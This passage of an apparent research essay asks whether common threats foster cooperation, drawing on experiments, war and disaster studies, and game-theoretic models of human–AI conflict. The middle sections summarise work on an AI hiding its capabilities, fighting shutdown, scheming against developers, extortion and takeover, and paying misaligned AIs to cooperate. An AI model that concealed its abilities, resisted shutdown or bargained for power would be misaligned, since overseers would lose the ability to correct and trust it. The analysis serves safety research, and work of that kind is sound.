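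Weber got better results by starting small. He let two people play until they were used to cooperating, then added others, a few at a time, until there were 12. When the newcomers had seen the earlier results, several groups kept their effort above the lowest level, and some stayed at 7. No group did this if it started with 12 people or if its newcomers had not seen the earlier results. Two or three powers might similarly establish a habit of restraint and then admit others, but they would have to start well before the danger became urgent.

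Exclusion works even better. The economist Arno Riedl and his colleagues let players choose whom to play with. Hard-working players shut out the others, who learned to work harder, and groups of every size tested reached the highest level of effort. Countries facing a global danger can exclude free-riders from trade. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. If losing that trade hurts a country more than free-riding helps it, each country wants to join as long as enough others do. The treaty then makes contributing worthwhile, which the danger alone had failed to do.

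Competition with another group also improved coordination in two experiments that De Jaegher and Hoyer cite. Of the weakest-link experiments, these come closest to including a common enemy. But the players earned more if their group won, so the rivalry changed the payoff from effort as well as how they felt about each other.

### When the future may be short

A threat can also weaken cooperation by making the two sides less likely to meet again. The payoffs determine how high this risk can be before cooperation fails. In the prisoner's dilemma between two countries, the payoffs were 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting and 3 for defecting alone. Let w be the chance that the countries meet again, and suppose again that one defection ends cooperation for good.

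A country that keeps cooperating can expect 2 + 2w + 2w² + …, or 2/(1 − w). One that defects at once gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good if w is one half or more. In general, w must be at least the gain from defecting once, divided by the sum of that gain and the loss in each later round. Here the gain and the loss are both 1.

Suppose two countries have a 90 per cent chance of continuing to deal with each other if both survive, and a chance h of being destroyed in each round. The chance of another round, w, is then 0.9 × (1 − h). This falls below one half, the point at which cooperation breaks down, only when h is above 44 per cent, so the countries could still cooperate under a considerable risk of extinction. If both got 1.5 instead of 1 when they defected, punishment would be less severe, and cooperation would break down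 once h was above 26 per cent.

So far, nothing the countries do has affected the danger. Suppose now that only extinction can end the game and that its chance is 60 per cent per round, whatever the countries do. Cooperating is worth 3.33 in total and defecting 3.67, so they defect. But if the chance of extinction falls to 20 per cent in rounds when both cooperate, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting is still worth 3.67. The short future that made defecting attractive is now a reason to cooperate, because cooperating lengthens it. Even a reduction from 60 to 54 per cent would make cooperating worth more than defecting.

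This result has limits. If the other country is going to defect anyway, cooperating gets you nothing and makes you no safer, so both may still defect. The argument also assumes that one defection ends cooperation, which is believable between two countries but much less so in a large group. Suppose 1,000 people together reduce the chance of extinction from 60 to 20 per cent, with each responsible for an equal share of the reduction. If one secretly defects, the chance rises only to 20.04 per cent. With the same payoffs, and if the others continue to cooperate, the defector can expect a total of about 15 instead of 10.

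People's beliefs about the danger matter as much as the danger itself. People who are sure they are doomed will act as if they can't change the chance of extinction, even if they can. A warning that makes disaster seem unavoidable could therefore reduce cooperation, while one that includes steps people can take could increase it.

The benefits of preventing a disaster may also come too late to interest the people who have to pay. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a later experiment by Milinski's team. People cooperated less when the reward for reaching a common goal was several weeks away, and less still when the benefit would go to future generations.

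### An online world about to end

*I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) analyses about 275 million records of what 81,174 players did during a test of *ArcheAge*, an online fantasy game in which thousands of people play in a shared world. The test ran for 11 weeks from December 2011, and then the game's Korean developer deleted every character and everything the players had built.

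Most players did not turn to murder as the test neared its end, which suggests that fear of later punishment was not all that had kept them in order. The game treated killing a character of one's own race as murder and penalised it, but the penalty meant little to a character that was about to disappear. Murders became more common relative to permitted killings in the last third of the test, but only 334 players committed one in the last two weeks, and some of them had been killing all along.

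Players who stayed until the end became more sociable, if anything. On their last day, they were especially likely to send more messages, exchange more items and form more parties, which are small groups that play together. The mood in the groups' public chat did not darken. Players who had chosen to leave earlier were more likely to go on a killing spree on their last day. Neither kind of player had a future in that world, but the early leavers had probably lost interest in the game and were leaving behind people who would keep playing.

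The players completed fewer quests and spent less time making their characters stronger, since the results would soon vanish. The study's title contrasts this behavior with a saying often attributed to Martin Luther, that he would still plant his apple tree if he knew the world would end tomorrow.

This is weak evidence about extinction, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Nobody died, and some players may have been through one of the three earlier tests. Players could also expect another test and then the finished game, so their friendships did not have to end. Those who stayed had chosen to, and there was no similar world that continued for comparison. Sending a message or joining a party also took very little effort.

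Above all, the players could do nothing to save their world, so they had no reason to organise a defence. Their behaviour suggests that people can remain friendly even when they have no future to protect. But building a defence is long, dull work that brings benefits only later, and the players stopped doing that kind of work.

### An experiment that could settle the question

*Common Threats and Cooperation*, a call for research from the publisher Frontiers, describes when common threats encourage or discourage cooperation as an open question. Experiments have not settled it, partly because they change several things at once. A threat can frighten people, shorten their future and make their contributions more valuable.

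A better experiment would separate these effects. Researchers could put people into groups of 2, 10 and 50 and have them play an ordinary public goods game for up to 20 rounds, with a month's pay at stake. Some groups would face no danger. Others would face a risk of elimination in each round, which they could lower by contributing. Elimination would end the game and all further earnings. Each of these groups would have a partner group that faced the same risk in each round but could do nothing to change it. Everyone would know which kind of group they were in.

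If fear alone makes people cooperate, the partner groups should contribute more than the groups in no danger. If a short future weakens cooperation, those partner groups should contribute less. If people respond mainly to the effect of their own contributions, cooperation should rise only where contributions lower the risk, and least in the groups of 50. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with pledges, and again with a human attacker who can see who has not contributed.

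## Whether a bargain with a stronger power can be trusted

People who doubt that their neighbours will help defend against an attacker may prefer to make terms, but that makes sense only if the attacker will keep to them. In an earlier example, a town kept its gates shut against an army that offered mercy, because the army would have gained more by sacking the town once inside.

### The promise inside a threat

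Schelling points out in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat needs a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" stops people only if they believe they will be safe when they stop. If they expect to be shot anyway, they may as well keep coming, or shoot first. Schelling sometimes tried to control his children by vaguely threatening to get angry, but the threat stopped working when one of them pointed out that he was already angry.

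A threatener's assurances are easier to believe in deterrence, when it only wants people to refrain from something. An army that threatens to fire on anyone who crosses a river confirms its assurance every day that nobody crosses and it holds its fire. Schelling calls threats that demand action "compellence". An army that orders people to move back a mile has to convince them that it won't then demand a second mile, which it can hardly do without a long record of keeping its word. Such demands are also harder to define, because "cooperate" has no obvious limit, while "leave me alone" is clear. Schelling adds in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that victims may need to know what the attacker does not want, as well as what it does.

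Klaatu's robots in *The Day the Earth Stood Still* pose a deterrent threat, since people only have to keep their violence on Earth to avoid attack. People more often seek a stronger power's favour in response to compellence, a threat meant to make them do something. If a machine told people to hand over their power stations, each one they gave up would leave them less able to refuse the next demand.

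### The bargaining model of war

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there is usually some division that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why the two sides sometimes fail to agree on one.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein uses a simple version of the model. Suppose two sides dispute resources worth 1. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each side can expect 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 0.4 to war.

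Weak parties can get deals too. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of what is at stake, and one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning the rest, that side can expect 72 per cent from fighting and the other side 8 per cent. A deal could then give the weaker side anything from 8 to 28 per cent. Even a side that was certain to lose could get up to 20 per cent, because its enemy would lose that much by fighting. But if the stronger side could win without losing anything, it would have no reason to offer a deal.

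Bargaining can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win a war. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each expects to get 0.56 of what is at stake by fighting, and no division can give both that much. Talking may not help, since each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Bargaining can also fail because what they are fighting over cannot be divided, though Fearon thought this was rare.

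The third possibility is a commitment problem, like the one that kept the town's gates shut. Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism underlies preventive wars, surprise attacks, and disputes over things that affect future strength, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia at Munich. In each case, after a large and rapid shift in power, the side that gained strength would no longer have a reason to keep the terms agreed earlier.

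### When power is about to shift

Suppose humans and an AI system are dividing resources worth 1 in each of two periods. Humans would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a fight now, but only a 10 per cent chance later. The winner of a fight now takes everything in both periods, and humans lose 0.1 from fighting even if they win. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to humans.

If the AI offers humans everything in the first period, they get 1. In the second period, they could expect 0.1 from a war, minus the 0.1 they would lose by fighting, for a net of 0. The AI therefore has no reason to give them more than a tiny share. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) uses the same reasoning, in which the rising side offers just enough to leave the declining side indifferent between peace and war. Peace is worth at most about 1 to humans, so no offer the AI can make today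 will stop them from fighting.

Small changes in the numbers can make peace possible:

| Chance of winning now | Chance of winning later | Cost of fighting to humans | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can give |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 10% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Humans fight only in the first row, where they are strong now and expect to become very weak. In the last two rows they accept peace, although they know they will have almost nothing in the second period. Humans could easily lose more than 0.1 in a war with an AI, so they might well accept peace on terms like these.

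A promise could prevent the war in the first row. Suppose fighting also reduces the AI's payoff by 0.1, so it can expect 0.7 from a war. If it gives humans everything in the first period and 0.2 in the second, humans get 1.2 and the AI gets 0.8, which is better for both than war. Humans would accept this promise if they thought the AI was more than 50 per cent likely to keep it. The AI would be willing to promise almost 0.3 in the second period to avoid a war, and humans would accept that if they thought the chance of the AI keeping its promise was a little above one in three.

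*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a bargain between states. It considers how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its rivals if AI gave it a decisive advantage. If the rivals were very confident that the United States would gain this advantage and use it against them, making such a promise would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible. If they were unsure, modest reassurances might be enough to keep them from attacking first.

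### Goldstein's argument about AI

Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity. He thinks such systems and humanity would be unusually likely to go to war if their aims conflicted.

Humans and AIs have never fought a war, so neither side could judge its chances from experience, and an AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a chance of victory. Humans might also assume that AI would always be a docile tool, and put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent. If a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, they would then demand at least 80 per cent of them. The AI would agree only if it thought its own chance of winning was 25 per cent or less.

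Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that an AI may also have a reason to hide its strength. If people plan to stop any AI that becomes too capable, a capable AI is better off looking weak, provided it wants to keep operating and loses little by hiding its strength. This applies even to an AI that means people no harm, so catching an AI hiding its abilities would not show that it was hostile.

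The expected shift in power may be the hardest problem. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor because it did not want to wait until Iraq had nuclear weapons. Goldstein argues that AI systems might gain power quickly because developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI systems can help improve their successors. Sudden changes are more dangerous than gradual ones because gradual changes may give the two sides time to adjust the terms.

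Some of the things that people and AI would want to bargain over would change the balance of power between them. If an AI agrees to have an off-switch, it becomes weaker in every later negotiation. If people let it improve itself a little, it becomes stronger, and they are less able to enforce the limit they agreed on.

Fear of a stronger power can make conflict with it more likely. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which people either trust an AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either stays peaceful or fights. An AI that expects a shutdown attempt has more to gain by fighting. Once it has no incentive to stay peaceful, conflict is the only equilibrium.

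Goldstein also thinks that a war between people and AI would be hard to limit. He describes it as a stag hunt in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies have often limited their wars without a treaty by settling on what Schelling called a focal point, an obvious limit such as stopping at a river or not using poison gas. Focal points may be harder to find in a war with an AI, which might have no territory, civilians or cities to match those of its enemy, and whose data centres might be inside human cities.

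Some of Goldstein's remedies would create similarities between the two sides. People could give AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or publish a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers. These might help limit a war but would do little about the shift in power. His proposal to limit the growth of AI capabilities would do more, because it could move people from the first row of the table to the second.

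He deliberately excludes machines vastly stronger than people, because they would have no reason to bargain. His argument therefore covers the period before superintelligence, when people and machines still have something to fear from each other.

### The case that a hostile machine would settle

Matthew Barnett of the AI company Mechanize argues that an AI with different goals from people would probably rather negotiate than fight, because both sides usually lose less by settling. He has also argued that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that both sides would lose trade by fighting. But as Mohseni notes, their proposal excludes the most capable systems, which might not need people or risk anything by attacking them.

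Thompson applies the argument to those systems too. In his zinc model, a superintelligence trades if people can credibly punish theft. He argues that it may hold back from stealing even if they cannot.

If several equally strong machines control different areas, people can move to one that takes less. If one machine controls everything, it still loses by taking so much that people stop producing. Suppose that stealing everything brings it 10 now and 2 in each later period, while a moderate tax brings it 5 in every period. If the machine values each period at 90 per cent of the one before, taxing is worth 50 in total and stealing is worth 28. Taxing is better as long as the machine values each period at more than 62.5 per cent of the one before. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient enough to prefer the tax. He warns that giving AI only short-term goals to make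 it safer could make it more likely to steal.

Finally, Thompson considers a machine that has only one opportunity to take anything. People could protect themselves by producing only what they need to live on. The machine can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it may pay for the zinc in advance. But the model assumes that the machine cannot take its payment back once it has the zinc. A real machine might, unless people had already used up the payment, as they would with food or medicine.

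These arguments give some reason to hope that people would survive, but not that they would live well. The single powerful machine in Thompson's model never trades, because it always gains more by taxing. He says that the same reasoning would apply if the machine enslaved people, since it would still benefit from their being productive.

The arguments also depend on people having something to offer. Thompson suggests that a machine might leave mining to people because it could better spend its time on harder problems. But a patient machine would have good reason to build its own mines, and after that it would lose little by letting people starve.

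### How much people could bargain for

Thompson compares the outcome with catastrophe, whereas Mohseni compares it with people's lives before AI. By Mohseni's standard, a peaceful agreement can still leave people worse off than if they had never built AI.

In Mohseni's model, an AI that does not care about people gives them resources only to avoid a loss of its own. Suppose people need 20 per cent of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI would lose half its output without human help, it could gain by giving them the full 20 per cent. If it would lose only a tenth, it would give them at most a tenth.

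People could make up the difference if they could do enough damage. Suppose the AI would lose another 15 per cent of what it could produce if relations broke down, for a total loss of 25 per cent. It could then accept giving people 20 per cent. But if it became ten times as productive and people could do only the same amount of damage, that 15 per cent would shrink to 1.5 per cent, and the deal would no longer be worthwhile for the AI.

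Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. An AI with much more bargaining power may give them only enough to keep them working. If several groups can supply the same thing, the AI can make them compete until none gets more than it would have without a deal. Control of the supply of computer chips might therefore protect only the people who have it.

One reply is that AI could create so much wealth that people would need only a tiny part of it. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, if resources become 100 times as productive in human hands, people can live as well as before on one per cent of them. A machine with even a little goodwill might give people that much, unless its demand for resources grew just as fast. But a machine that had no goodwill, needed nothing from people and feared nothing from them would still gain by keeping the one per cent.

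Mohseni agrees with Barnett that a machine might leave people alone. People would keep what they had, provided the machine could get what it wanted without touching any of it. But a machine could harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

### What could hold a machine to its word

A power that needs allies has a reason to keep its promises. Schelling quotes an ancient account in which Rome asked the Volciani, a people in Spain, to join it against Carthage. They refused because Rome had just failed to defend its ally Saguntum, and their elder advised the Romans to look for friends where no one had heard of Saguntum.

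A machine that dealt with other powerful machines might worry about its reputation in the same way, but those machines might not care how it treated people. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that people could seize an AI's property without much fear that their own would be next, because they could treat humans and AIs as separate cases. Machines could make the same distinction. A single machine stronger than everyone else combined would have no need to protect its reputation.

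A machine also has a reason to keep its word while it still needs human help, but only for that long. Mohseni gives the example of horses and mules in the United States, whose numbers fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live on income from what they own, as retired people do, if humans and machines accepted the same laws. Something would have to enforce those laws after people had lost the power to do so. Mohseni argues that the enforcer would have to be either another AI, which people would also need to trust, or a restriction built into the machine itself.

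Computer systems may be able to make commitments that people cannot. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes contracts that use mathematical proof to prevent AI agents from breaking their commitments, though the guarantee still rests on assumptions the parties must accept. This could help with the two-period problem, because a machine that could not break its commitment would keep it even without an incentive to do so.

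But the same methods can make threats more credible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems able to bind themselves could use that ability for extortion. A machine's threat to destroy a city unless people paid would be much more frightening if the machine had made itself unable to back down.

A commitment needs to be in place early to protect people from a superintelligence. Mohseni points out that the commitment would have to bind a machine that might later be clever enough to find a way around it. The terms would also depend on how strong each side was when they agreed, so people would get a better deal while they could still halt the development of more powerful AI.

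When the difference in power is very large, need, law and the fear of damage give the weaker side little protection by themselves. Rival machines might restrain each other, but only if they do not join forces and people still have something the machines want. The best protection would be a restriction that the machine could not, or did not want to, remove. People could bargain for such a restriction before the machine became too strong, but after that they would have to rely on its design.

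### Paying AI systems to cooperate

For now, people are usually the stronger party, and some researchers want them to offer AI systems deals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers an AI that secretly has different goals from its developers but is too weak to take over. More capable systems will soon replace it, and they may not share its goals either, so it might prefer a modest payment from people to a small chance of being on the winning side later.

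In return, the AI would stop sabotaging its developers' work, reveal its true goals, and help make later systems safe. Because an AI cannot own property or sue anyone, a foundation would hold the payment for it. Most of the money would stay invested until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI could then spend it on anything harmless.

*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* gives a formula for when a misaligned AI would cooperate. Suppose the AI values the payment at 10 and an AI takeover at 100. People have an 80 per cent chance of staying in control if it works against them and an 85 per cent chance if it helps them. It gets the payment only if it helps and people stay in control. Helping is then worth 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 100, or 23.5, while working against people is worth 0.20 × 100, or 20, so the AI helps.

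That result depends on the AI trusting people to pay. If it thinks they are only 50 per cent likely to do so, helping is worth 19.25, and it does better to work against them. The result also depends on the AI being fairly weak. If its help would raise people's chance of staying in control from 80 to 95 per cent, helping would be worth only 14.5 even if it were certain of payment. The AI systems whose help people most need are therefore the hardest to persuade with an offer of payment.

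People could offer AI systems more, but would have to make the offer believable. According to Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, AI systems are badly placed to judge whether an offer is genuine because people control so much of what the systems see. Researchers often test them with invented situations, so an AI could reasonably suspect that an offer was another test. Some researchers have proposed that AI companies mark genuine offers with a signal they promise never to use falsely. The companies would also compensate AI systems they had deceived in safety tests.

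A company may also lack the power to keep its promise. A reader commenting on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* objects that no company can come close to guaranteeing how people will treat its AI models in the distant future. Such promises could make human promises in general less believable.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete quickly. For example, an AI could show how it had cheated on a test, and people could check this and pay at once. Deals that ask an AI not to take over are much harder, because people may not be able to tell whether it is keeping its word until it is too late. There may also be little time to make them, because if AI improves quickly enough, its developers could go from not needing a deal to being unable to offer enough.

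Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an early experiment on how AI systems respond to such offers. Researchers let Claude 3 Opus, a model Anthropic released in 2024, object to tasks it did not want to do, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice if it objected. It accepted this deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But the money had no more effect than an offer to pass its objections on to the person responsible for model welfare at Anthropic. The model seems to have responded to the chance to object, and the payment may have made no difference.

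Paying AI systems for evidence that they have schemed could also backfire, because a system could scheme, keep the evidence, and sell it later. An AI that admits to having the wrong goals gives its developers a reason to change them, so the payment would have to be worth more to it than the goals it might lose.

Redwood Research limits its proposal mainly to systems with no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. A system with a good chance of taking over might demand a large share of the future, and it would have less reason to wait for people to give it what it could take. A deal with a weaker system might still protect people from more powerful successors, but only if it helped them detect or prevent a takeover, because the successors would not have agreed to the deal.

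## How people behaved in wars and disasters

People have more reason to rely on each other when they can put little trust in an attacker's promises, and wars and disasters give some evidence of whether they do. Sierra Leone's civil war, from 1991 to 2002, killed more than 50,000 civilians and displaced about two million people, nearly half the population. The economists John Bellows and Edward Miguel studied a survey of more than 10,000 households taken three to five years after the war. People whose households had suffered a death, an injury or displacement were 6.5 percentage points more likely than others to attend community meetings and 2.6 points more likely to vote. They also joined more groups and did more to maintain local roads.

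### People who had lived through a war

In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), Bauer, Blattman and colleagues combined the data from this study with data from 15 others, which covered wars in Uganda, Burundi, Nepal, Georgia and elsewhere. People exposed to violence scored about 0.08 standard deviations higher than others on an index of all the kinds of cooperation in the studies. This difference is small enough that if you picked one person from each group at random, the one exposed to violence would score higher about 52 per cent of the time.

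The increase was larger, at 0.18, in experimental games, where people made choices with real money. Trust and voting hardly changed.

In the games, exposure to violence raised generosity and cooperation towards a person's own village, class or ethnic group by about 0.25 standard deviations, but towards outsiders by only 0.04, which could easily be chance. In one experiment in Sierra Leone, eight years after the war, people anonymously divided money between themselves and another person. Those who had directly experienced violence were 23 percentage points less likely than other participants to be selfish towards people from their own village, but they treated people from a distant village no better than the others did.

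Young street footballers in Sierra Leone who had more exposure to the war gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents. They were also more likely to get a yellow or red card.

In most of these studies, the outsiders were strangers rather than former enemies. Tajikistan's civil war, though, had often set neighbours against each other, so people who played a game with an anonymous partner from their own village might be matched with a former enemy. People exposed to violence during the war trusted their partners less, especially where the opposing sides lived close together. But they were more likely to join local groups, where they could choose their company.

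The effects seemed to last, since studies done 12 or 13 years after a war found no less cooperation than studies done soon after one. Bauer and colleagues suspect that war changes what people care about, because the effects outlast the danger and appear even in young children. If people had cooperated only because they were poor and needed each other's help, aid might have had a similar effect. But a large aid programme in Sierra Leone raised incomes without making villagers more cooperative.

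War may also change who is left to take part in a study. Imagine 100 people in a badly hit village, half of whom are good at cooperating. If ten of the others die or leave, the share of cooperators rises from 50 to 56 per cent, although nobody has become more cooperative. That rise is almost as large as the increase in meeting attendance in Sierra Leone. Attackers may also target leading families, who were already more active in their communities. Researchers tried to allow for this by comparing people within the same village, adjusting for their prewar wealth and status, and looking separately at those who had been children during the war. A study in Uganda started from a list of prewar residents and tried to account for those who had died.

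A study that compares war victims with their neighbours in the same village would find no effect if the war had made everyone there equally generous.

### A larger review

Barceló (2025), in *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence*, reanalysed data from 172 studies in more than 50 countries. About a quarter of the studies were natural experiments or had similar designs, which make it easier to separate the effects of violence from pre-existing differences. The figures below show the change in each outcome, in standard deviations, when exposure to violence rises by one standard deviation, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier figures. "Unclear" marks results that are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

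| Outcome | All studies | Stronger designs only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joining social groups | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Political participation, such as protests and petitions | 0.06 | 0.04 (unclear) |
| Altruism | 0.05 (unclear) | Below zero (unclear) |
| Trust in people generally | About 0 | About 0 |
| Trust in one's own side | 0.05 | 0.03 (unclear) |
| Identifying with one's own side | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Voting for one's own side | 0.12 | 0.13 |
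| Hostility to the wartime enemy | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Seeing the wartime enemy as a threat | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Even the result for joining groups is doubtful. It was stronger when people reported their own exposure to violence than when researchers used official records, so faulty memories may have inflated it. It was also no longer clear after Barceló corrected for small studies being more likely to be published when their results are striking. The hostility to former enemies held up under both checks and showed little sign of fading over time.

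Barceló presents these findings as a challenge to the earlier review's optimism, but the two reviews agree on a good deal. The earlier review's strongest result was also about people's own groups, and Bauer and colleagues warned that such loyalty could lead to new conflicts. Barceló's larger review does undermine the hope that war makes people more generous in general.

The hostility was also fairly specific to groups involved in the war. Exposure to violence did not consistently make people more authoritarian or less tolerant of uninvolved groups. Some studies found more sympathy for outsiders, including greater support for refugees among people who had been victims themselves. Hall, Kahn and colleagues (2021) suggest in *War exposure, altruism and the recalibration of welfare tradeoffs* that people's sensitivity to threat may help explain why studies disagree about generosity to outsiders.

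Conscripts have little say in whether they serve in a combat zone, so studying them helps separate the effects of violence from differences in who is exposed to it. Kibris and Cesur (2022), in *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?*, studied Turkish conscripts and found little sign that exposure to armed conflict made them take more part in social or political life. It did make them more hostile to minorities and more opposed to settling conflicts peacefully. Kibris, Pickard and Uler ran a donation experiment for *The impact of exposure to armed conflict on altruistic and parochial preferences* and found that exposure reduced gifts to outsiders but left gifts to people's own group unchanged, whereas the common-enemy effect would predict larger gifts to the group. But conscripts go home to places that may have seen no fighting, so these studies are better evidence of how violence affects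 individuals than of how danger affects communities.

### While a war was going on

Nearly all these studies measured cooperation after the fighting, but one happened to measure it during a war too. Ayelet Gneezy had run some games at a retirement community in Tel Aviv and planned to repeat them after a terrorist attack. About nine months later, in 2006, a 34-day war broke out between Israel and Hezbollah. She recruited new volunteers from the same community during the war and again a year after it. Live Science's *War's Cost* describes the results, which Gneezy published with the anthropologist Daniel Fessler.

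In one game, a player proposed how to divide some money, and a second player could accept the offer or leave both with nothing. About 12 per cent of second players rejected an offer of 30 per cent of the money in peacetime, compared with 40 per cent during the war. If the sum were $10, rejecting that offer would mean giving up $3 to stop an ungenerous partner from getting $7.

In the other game, the first player could send up to $50 to a partner, who received three times the amount sent and could send some back. In peacetime, partners returned about the same proportion however much they had received. During the war, they returned about 25 per cent of the amount sent when it was a few dollars, but 150 per cent when it was the full $50, which split the tripled money equally.

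These results fit Hugh-Jones and Zultan's prediction that members of a threatened group become more sensitive to whether others are helping. Punishing people who do not help can also make cooperation worthwhile in a prisoner's dilemma by changing the payoffs. But Fessler told Live Science that the war might have made people stricter about rules in general, not just about cooperation.

A year later, behaviour was back to normal. This makes it less likely that a gradual change in Israel caused the difference, though the study had no comparison group outside the war. The study was also small, with a sample of 50 people according to Bauer and colleagues. The quick return to normal need not conflict with the lasting effects in Sierra Leone, where most people had suffered violence themselves. The volunteers in Tel Aviv lived through a short war that was mostly fought elsewhere. Someone organising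 a defence would need the kind of cooperation they showed, and would want it to last longer than a month.

### When a threat unites a group

Stein (1976) reviewed research from four disciplines in *Conflict and Cohesion* and concluded that it was "not uniformly true" that outside conflict unites a group. The conditions usually drawn from his review for this effect are that the threat affects all members alike, that acting together can help, and that the group already has some unity and a leadership able to enforce it. Villages in Sierra Leone met more of these conditions than the divided villages of Tajikistan did, while humanity as a whole has no leadership that could enforce unity.

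A united group can still act unwisely. Rempel and Fisher (1997), in *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict*, found that large increases in perceived threat were associated with worse problem-solving, even in groups that had become more united. Groups with high and rising unity also got worse at solving problems, whether or not they felt more threatened. One explanation is groupthink, in which members value agreement so much that they stop questioning bad ideas.

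Weisel and Zultan (2021), in *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation*, argue that people help their group when they think a threat endangers the group, but look after themselves when they think it endangers them personally. For example, Americans rallied behind President Bush after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but those with personal ties to the victims were less likely to support him.

Researchers tested this with a game between two groups of three. Each player could keep some money or give it up to help their own group and hurt the other. In an earlier version by other researchers, 55 per cent of players contributed, compared with 27 per cent in a game that had the same incentives within the group but no rival group.

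Weisel and Zultan kept the payoffs the same and changed only the instructions. When the instructions compared the two groups' total contributions, having a rival group raised contributions from 33 to 55 per cent among players already inclined to help others. When the instructions described how each contribution would affect players personally, having a rival group lowered contributions from 61 to 31 per cent.

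The second wording might have caused the drop by making players think less about acting together, rather than less about a shared danger. To check this, the researchers ran a version in which only one group could hurt the other. The wording affected the group in danger but had no significant effect on the safe group.

An existential threat endangers both the group and each person in it, so this principle alone cannot predict people's response. The experiment suggests that how leaders and the news describe the danger could affect how people react. But even when the rival group increased cooperation, all six players could end up worse off, because equal contributions from the two groups cancelled out and the players got nothing in return.

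Research on wars only partly supports the idea that a shared threat is what increases cooperation. Studies that measured violence against whole communities found larger increases in cooperation than those that measured violence against particular people or households. But people who had suffered personally still became somewhat more cooperative on average in the review by Bauer and colleagues, and victims of crime showed at least as large an increase as victims of war.

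### An enemy shared by rival groups

In the wars discussed so far, the groups were usually fighting each other. The social psychologist Felicitas Flade and her colleagues studied what happens when members of different groups have a common enemy. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, she describes experiments in which people saw the names or faces of several speakers alongside their statements about either daily life or a common threat, such as terrorism or disease. Participants later had to remember who had said what.

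When participants confused one speaker with another, their mistakes showed how they had sorted the speakers. With four Jewish and four Arab speakers, for example, someone who mistook an Arab speaker for any of the other seven at random would choose another Arab three times out of seven. Choosing another Arab much more often would suggest that the person had been thinking of the speakers as Arabs and Jews. Participants made fewer of these same-group mistakes when the speakers discussed a common enemy, whether the groups were Black and White people or men and women. The same happened with Israeli Jews and Arabs, even though the subject was the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

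The effect is easy to produce because the speakers did not have to like each other or work together, and the participants did not have to be in danger themselves. This also limits what we can learn from it. Nobody gave up anything for a member of the other group, and people can stop thinking of someone as an Arab or a Jew without becoming willing to help that person. The boys in Sherif's study did work together across group lines, but they faced a broken water supply rather than an enemy.

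### Disasters

Disasters usually bring people together at first. According to Weisel and Zultan, researchers have found that people are more trusting, more willing to help and feel a stronger sense of belonging after disasters, including the 2010 earthquake in Chile. But people often become disillusioned later and then support each other less.

Generosity also depends on how badly people are hit. After a cyclone, people who had contact with victims became more generous in experimental games, while people whose own property was damaged became less generous. Local companies in the United States gave more to charity after small disasters and less after major ones. Similarly, after mass shootings, Americans in general give more, but people in the affected places give less.

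Financial loss probably explains some of this, since people who have just lost a house have less to give away. But few people lose money in a mass shooting, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

### The pandemic, among neighbours and among countries

According to Flade, Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev at a 1985 summit in Geneva whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States, and a puzzled Gorbachev said it would. COVID-19 was the closest test of that promise since then, because it threatened every country within a few months, regardless of alliances.

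Many people were quick to help those nearby. In March 2020, Britain's health service asked for 250,000 volunteers to run errands for people who were isolating and keep them company by phone. About 750,000 signed up within days.

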